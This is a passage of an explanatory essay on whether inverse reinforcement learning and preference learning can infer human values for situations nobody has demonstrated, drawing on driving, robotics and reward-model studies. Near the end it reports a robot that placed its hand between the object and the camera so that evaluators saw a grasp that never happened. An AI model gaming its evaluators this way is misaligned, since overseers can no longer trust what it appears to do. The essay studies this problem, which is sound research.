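Karnchanachari and colleagues made a more direct test of missing situations. They trained a planner by imitation on data from Las Vegas and then tested it in four cities, in a simulation where the other cars reacted to it. The scores run from 0 to 1:

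| Test city | Score |
|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 0.57 |
| Boston | 0.50 |
| Pittsburgh | 0.32 |
| Singapore | 0.18 |

Singapore drives on the left, which probably explains much of its low score. Pittsburgh's result is harder to interpret. The planner had never seen the local custom about who goes first at left turns, but Pittsburgh's scenarios might also be harder for any planner. Comparing this planner with one trained in Pittsburgh would help separate these explanations.

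A simple rule-based planner scored 0.76 across the cities, compared with 0.67 for an imitation planner trained on the full dataset. The simulated cars followed similar rules, which may have given the rule-based planner an unfair advantage. In a public competition on the same benchmark, the top entry was also mostly rule-based and used a learned model to refine its longer-term plans.

This experiment used copied behaviour, so it doesn't show how well a reward learned in Las Vegas would have worked in Singapore. A reward for keeping to the right would fail there because traffic drives on the left, but a reward for keeping near the centre of the correct lane could still work if the map marked the correct lanes.

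### Why fielded systems are hard to learn from

Nobody knows a real driver's true reward, so Google measured how well its routes agreed with drivers' routes, and Motional measured collisions, comfort and distance from the expert's path. A planner can agree closely with drivers on familiar roads and still have the wrong reward for driving in a flood.

Companies also choose where to use their systems. Motional had good reasons to keep DriveIRL out of construction zones, but as a result there is no record of how well it drives in them. The systems that reach the road are also likely to be those whose engineers have already found and patched many of the gaps.

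When a fielded system fails, its reward may not be the cause. The car might have failed to detect a cyclist, predicted her movements badly, or had no suitable path to choose. Rerunning the same system with only the training data changed would help separate these causes. The DriveIRL researchers did this when they removed the noise, but they tested ordinary scenarios, and the same kind of test for a rare situation requires recordings of it.

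### Searching for rare situations

Recent driving research has focused heavily on finding and handling rare situations, though the three studies below are not about inverse reinforcement learning. *SAIL* (2026), which is about predicting how vehicles will move, reports that learned predictions get much worse in rare, dangerous situations, and that attempts to fix this often make predictions worse in common situations. A planner with a perfect reward would still have this problem, because it needs to predict what other drivers will do to tell which path is safest.

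*nuReasoning* (2026) describes a dataset of rare driving situations. Its developers used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model that can interpret video, to score clips from 1 for routine driving to 10 for extremely rare events. A clip with a strange object gets a high score only if the object makes the car react, such as by braking.

This is a sensible way to find difficult driving, but it could remove useful evidence for inverse reinforcement learning. If a driver passes a plastic bag in the road without reacting, that suggests bags don't matter to her. A learner trained only on clips where drivers reacted might infer that every strange object is a reason to brake. The search is also limited to situations the cars have already encountered.

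Another approach is to use a model's failures to identify situations it can't handle reliably. *CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving model on questions and answers about traffic, then improved it with examples of people taking over when it failed. The model succeeded in 50% of scenarios on Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark, 15 percentage points more than earlier methods. After learning from takeovers, it also did better in similar situations. This method collects demonstrations that skilled drivers seldom provide, but a person has to notice the danger in time. The model still failed in half of the scenarios, which shows that rare situations remained a serious problem for this kind of model in 2025.

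### More places for robots to practise

Robot researchers can control how varied their demonstrations are more easily than driving companies can. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes robots that learned to handle objects by imitation, without inferring a reward. The researchers varied the number of environments and objects in the training data and tested the robots on new environments and objects.

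Performance followed an approximate power law in the number of training environments and objects, so each doubling improved the result by about the same factor. Robots trained in 32 environments, with a different object in each and 50 demonstrations per object, succeeded about 90% of the time in new environments with new objects. Those 1,600 demonstrations amount to less than 1% of the number of scenarios in DriveIRL's data, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

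The result fits Villin and colleagues' finding, in simulation, that learned rewards transfer better when the demonstrations come from several environments, but the reasons may differ. A robot that copies actions has to recognise a cup on an unfamiliar table under unfamiliar light, and training in more rooms probably helps with that. Inferring a reward also requires evidence of what the person wants, and if she always puts the cup in the same kind of place, 32 rooms might reveal little more about that than one.

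## Whether human behaviour can show values for situations nobody has demonstrated

A robot that puts cups away needs to learn only a tiny part of what its owner wants. Stuart Russell, who set out the standard form of inverse reinforcement learning with Ng, has proposed using the method to teach AI systems human values in general. Such systems might eventually become more powerful than any person and so face choices that no person has faced. Few experiments have tested whether human behaviour could teach them enough for those choices, and most of the debate consists of arguments.

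### Plentiful records with systematic gaps

Steinhardt and Evans call the approach promising but describe several pitfalls in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an essay that the AI Alignment Forum republished in 2018. One pitfall concerns data. In principle, any record of human behaviour could serve as a demonstration. Facebook's logs alone contain trillions of data points, and videos, novels and history books add many more.

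Most records of human behaviour don't come as states and actions. A film of two pilots skips forward in time and may not show one of them nudging the controls. If a pilot punches an attacker by reflex, an algorithm needs a rule for deciding whether the punch reflects his values. It can't learn that rule from the film, which doesn't show what went on in his mind.

Computer logs are tidier because they can store both what was on the screen and what the person clicked. But they leave out people who rarely use computers, and they contain little about physical activities. Even a heavy user's log has systematic gaps. A student's log might include most of the hours she spent reading course notes, but not the exam she passed or the internship she got as a result. The log would therefore lack her reason for studying, and another year of logging would leave the same gap. Steinhardt and Evans conclude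 that the method needs curated data.

Internet services also tend to hold short records of many people rather than long records of one person, which makes it hard to tell how individuals' behaviour changes over time. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate this difficulty with election polls, but it also arises with traffic counts. If the share of drivers using the toll tunnel rises from 20% to 22%, perhaps 2% of all drivers switched to it, or perhaps 6% switched to it and 4% switched away.

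### Ninety-nine dull days

Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a system could predict her behaviour very well while completely misunderstanding it:

| Theory | Days predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| She enjoys boring tasks | 99 of 100 |
| She is working towards the goal | 100 of 100 |
| She is working towards the goal, but will take two days off | 98 of 100 |

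The third theory is right about her values and wrong about a detail, yet it scores lower than the first. If the goal is an exam in a hall without computers, the log stops at day 99 and the first theory scores 100%. The first theory's mistake matters when a shortcut to the goal appears. A system that has learned this theory will predict that she ignores the shortcut, and if it acts for her, it might find additional boring tasks for her.

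Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, but this is difficult without already knowing what the person values. They also consider the objection that a detailed log of someone's behaviour would reveal their goal, because people who study for an exam study differently from people who enjoy studying. They think this is reasonable, but note that models based on underlying structure have sometimes predicted less accurately than models without it. For example, language models that treated a sentence as a string of words predicted the next word better than models built on grammatical trees.

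### Disarmament and Covid-19

Values can also vary with the subject. An October 2022 post by Jan Wehner, listed in LessWrong's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* index, is about the data needed to learn human values. Wehner compares a discussion of nuclear disarmament with one about Covid-19 measures. People value safety in both but express it differently, and in Wehner's view freedom is at stake only in the second. A machine that observed only the first would have no evidence of how people weigh freedom against safety.

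Wehner concludes that a simple learner needs enough data from every context, though better transfer methods might reduce this requirement. Social media data is easy to collect but would miss many of the contexts in which people express their values.

The pandemic example is less discouraging if different contexts share features. Arguments about speed limits, seat belts and smoking bans also involve trading freedom against safety, so a learner might be able to use those instead of data from an earlier pandemic. It would still have to assume that people make roughly the same trade-off in an emergency as on an ordinary day.

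In the comments, one reader said that context dependence didn't seem to be a crucial obstacle. The reader thought the central and possibly much harder problems were that people plan badly and don't know everything the AI knows. The reader also argued that if a slightly wrong model of human planning led to catastrophic rewards, researchers should find that out before spending years on the rest. Wehner agreed that these seemed the hardest problems.

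### Mistakes that more coverage would not correct

Steinhardt and Evans simulated one such mistake. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and leaves it until the last day. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or not at all, because waiting only delays the reward. After six days in which she relaxed, a standard soft-optimal model gave a very high probability that finishing was worth less to her than the effort it would take. A second model, which included the possibility that she gives too much weight to the present, never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

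A demonstrator's ignorance causes similar errors. If someone walks to a café without knowing that it has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk.

The case of Bob, a long-term smoker, is harder. He would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking therefore predicts his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations, including ones that haven't happened. Steinhardt and Evans argue that a standard algorithm wouldn't learn his true values even from an endless series of random hypothetical situations. People who think he doesn't value smoking rely on what they know about addiction, which is hard to state as a formal assumption. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* claims more generally that no simple definition separates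 a bias from a preference without some connection to human judgement.

This supports the reader's reply to Wehner, because complete coverage would leave Bob's case unsolved. Skalse and Abate have proved how far an expert can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong, but using their result requires knowing how far real people depart from them. Coverage is a separate problem, because even with a perfect model of human error, nobody could infer the commuter's dislike of tolls from a log in which tolls made no difference to any route.

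Wider coverage can also help identify mistakes. If the person who walked to the closed café checks its opening hours the next time, the second trip is evidence that she wanted a drink. Steinhardt and Evans mention proposals to rely on choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. Such choices are probably rare in most logs, so a learner that relied on them would have far fewer demonstrations and larger gaps in coverage.

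### Kindness and backflips

In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, 2022), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that the successes of inverse reinforcement learning would extend to ethics. Researchers had used it to train machines to play video games and to teach robots to do backflips, but she thought kindness and good behaviour were much more complex and dependent on context than anything machines had learned with it. For example, we want AI systems to be truthful, but we may also want them to withhold some of the truth to protect someone's privacy or safety, or to avoid insulting them.

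Mitchell was responding to Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book on AI alignment. Christian was more optimistic and thought it "not such a stretch" to replace the vague concept of a backflip with a vaguer one, such as helpfulness or kindness.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip that nobody had demonstrated. They showed a person pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They designed the method for tasks that people can recognise but can't necessarily demonstrate. The algorithm looks for a reward function that fits the answers, applying the maximum-entropy formula to the two clips instead of to demonstrated routes. The robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from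 human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, and that the result was much less elegant.

The backflip is therefore not evidence that a reward learned from demonstrations works in situations they don't cover. It gives Christian's view some support, because a person conveyed a hard-to-define concept without having to perform it. But a backflip looks much the same wherever it happens, so it doesn't answer Mitchell's objection that kindness looks different in different situations.

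### From untried to impossible

Mitchell wrote that it was unclear whether methods like inverse reinforcement learning could teach human values, which is a fair description of the evidence she had. Researchers have tried the method mainly on narrow tasks, but that alone is little reason to think it will fail on values. Suppose someone gives it a 50% chance of learning kindness, then finds out that nobody has tried. The estimate should stay at about 50%, unless researchers would have been more likely to try, or to publish, if the method worked. A failed attempt, by contrast, would be evidence against the method.

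A direct test would be to learn a reward from kind behaviour in some settings, such as among friends, and apply it in others, such as telling an employee that she has lost her job. Fanconi and colleagues ran a similar test by learning a reward from medical solutions and applying it to arithmetic, but those questions had correct answers. A test of kindness would instead need people to judge the results, and they might disagree.

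Some evidence has accumulated since 2022, mostly from language models, but the results are mixed. Researchers now routinely train rewards for helpfulness, the first of Christian's examples. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports that helpfulness and harmlessness can interfere with each other when one reward model learns both. Kutasov and colleagues' success with advice on ethical dilemmas suggests that language models can apply context-dependent concepts in unfamiliar situations, although that work didn't infer a reward.

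### "Love" and "Freedom"

Value biases from pretraining can fill the gaps in a learned reward, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) helped to show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They studied ten leading reward models that developers had trained on human preferences. Each had started as a general language model, either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The researchers used questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward each model gave to every possible one-token answer.

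Of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the one based on Gemma gave its highest rewards to versions of "Love" and the one based on Llama to versions of "Freedom". The pattern was similar across all ten models. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring answers from the Gemma-based models were about relationships and none were about individual achievement or independence. For the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were about relationships and 2.3 were about achievement or independence.

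The original language models already differed in the same way before any reward training. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both, using the same data and settings for each comparison, and found that the difference was surprisingly durable across different sources and amounts of data.

A likely explanation is that the preference data don't fully determine how to rank love and freedom, so the starting model affects the answer, much as the designer's starting value does for tolls when a log contains no toll roads. This needn't be harmful, because a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about love and freedom, which makes its starting point better informed than an arbitrary number. But two developers with the same data could still build machines that value different things. The experiment also collected one-word answers rather than decisions, so it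 doesn't show that the two kinds of model would favour different Covid-19 rules.

### Actions no human has taken

Steinhardt and Evans observe that a software agent would never perform most of the actions in videos and books, and they raise this as a problem for copying people's behaviour. A reward function has an advantage over copying because it can score the results of an action that no person is able to take. But those scores are useful only if they are right about results that no person has ever chosen or avoided.

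*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls the difficulty of inferring values for situations nobody has demonstrated the *value generalization problem*. For example, de Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had occasion to show it. Data from other people can sometimes fill such gaps, as when Spotify predicts whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band. This doesn't work for new technologies or new kinds of catastrophe, which have no precedent in anyone's data. The problem also grows with the machine's abilities, because a system that can reshape a city needs far more information about its users' values than one that only picks the next song.

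The more untried actions a machine can choose from, the more likely it is to choose a bad one by mistake. Suppose a familiar action is worth 2 points and every untried action is worth 0. The machine's estimates for the untried actions are right on average, but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. With ten untried actions, there is a 21% chance that at least one will look better than the familiar action. With a hundred, the chance is 90%, and with a thousand it is almost 100%. A machine that always picks the action with the highest estimate loses 2 points whenever this happens. The cautious approach in Inverse Reward Design would reduce such losses, but the machine would also miss untried actions that turn out to be better than the familiar one.

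De Font-Reaulx's reply is that people's values aren't a list of unrelated items. Someone who has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin can be confident that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because he presumably cares about his health. A machine could make the same kind of inference with this formula:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

V(o) is the total value of an outcome o, and r(o) is the part the person values for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of another outcome x. For example, suppose having flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and she thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 8%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.12 × 10, or 1.2 points, even if she gets nothing else out of it.

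A standard algorithm given Miriam's vaccination as a demonstration might assign the 1.2 points to vaccination itself. It would then assign no value to a later nasal spray that prevented flu just as well. This is the same kind of error as crediting the left road with the value of the bakery it leads to. A machine that represented why Miriam wanted the vaccine would value the spray correctly without a demonstration.

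This reply works best for outcomes that are clearly good or bad by familiar standards. De Font-Reaulx argues that a normal human attitude to an unprecedented catastrophe should be easy to infer, because it would destroy so much that people are known to value. That seems right, and it is a good answer to the claim that every new outcome needs its own demonstration. The proposal remains theoretical, without an experiment to show how well a machine could apply it.

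It is less helpful when a new action serves one basic value at the expense of another. Suppose a machine could schedule every driver in the city so that nobody queued. The commuter would save ten minutes a day, with each minute worth one point, but would no longer decide when to leave home. From her other values, the machine might infer that she would hate to miss breakfast with her children. It would still need to estimate how much she values deciding for herself, which belongs in r(o). If that is worth 3 points a day, the scheme gives her a net gain of 7 points a day, but if it is worth 30, she loses 20. No driver's log contains this choice, although her behaviour in other parts of her life might provide a clue.

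De Font-Reaulx also raises another form of Bob's problem, asking whether an AI should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they believe it is harmless. De Font-Reaulx leaves the question open.

### Comparing instead of demonstrating

The reader who disagreed with Wehner also expected preference comparisons to work better than inverse reinforcement learning. They do remove one obstacle, because the commuter could say whether she would prefer the scheduling scheme without having lived under it. Researchers can also collect comparisons of the learner's own behaviour as it changes, much as DAgger collects expert actions for the states its clone reaches.

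But comparisons need coverage too. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips came from an agent that could barely play, and the reward learned from them captured only part of the game. Collecting comparisons throughout training worked better because the clips reflected the agent's behaviour as it changed.

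Someone or something still has to choose the clips. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked less well than choosing pairs at random. It would also miss any mistake that all the models shared. For example, if none of the clips involved a loss of freedom, the models might all give it no weight and so make similar predictions.

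The people making the comparisons can also be wrong in ways that more comparisons won't fix. The method allows for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, making it look like a grasp. Other evaluators watching from the same angle would probably have made the same mistake. The researchers knew what a real grasp looked like, so they were able to fix the problem by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

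People can judge a backflip from a clip of a second or two, but they would have to rely on forecasts to compare two ways of running a city's traffic for thirty years. They can't object to a consequence that the forecasts leave out.
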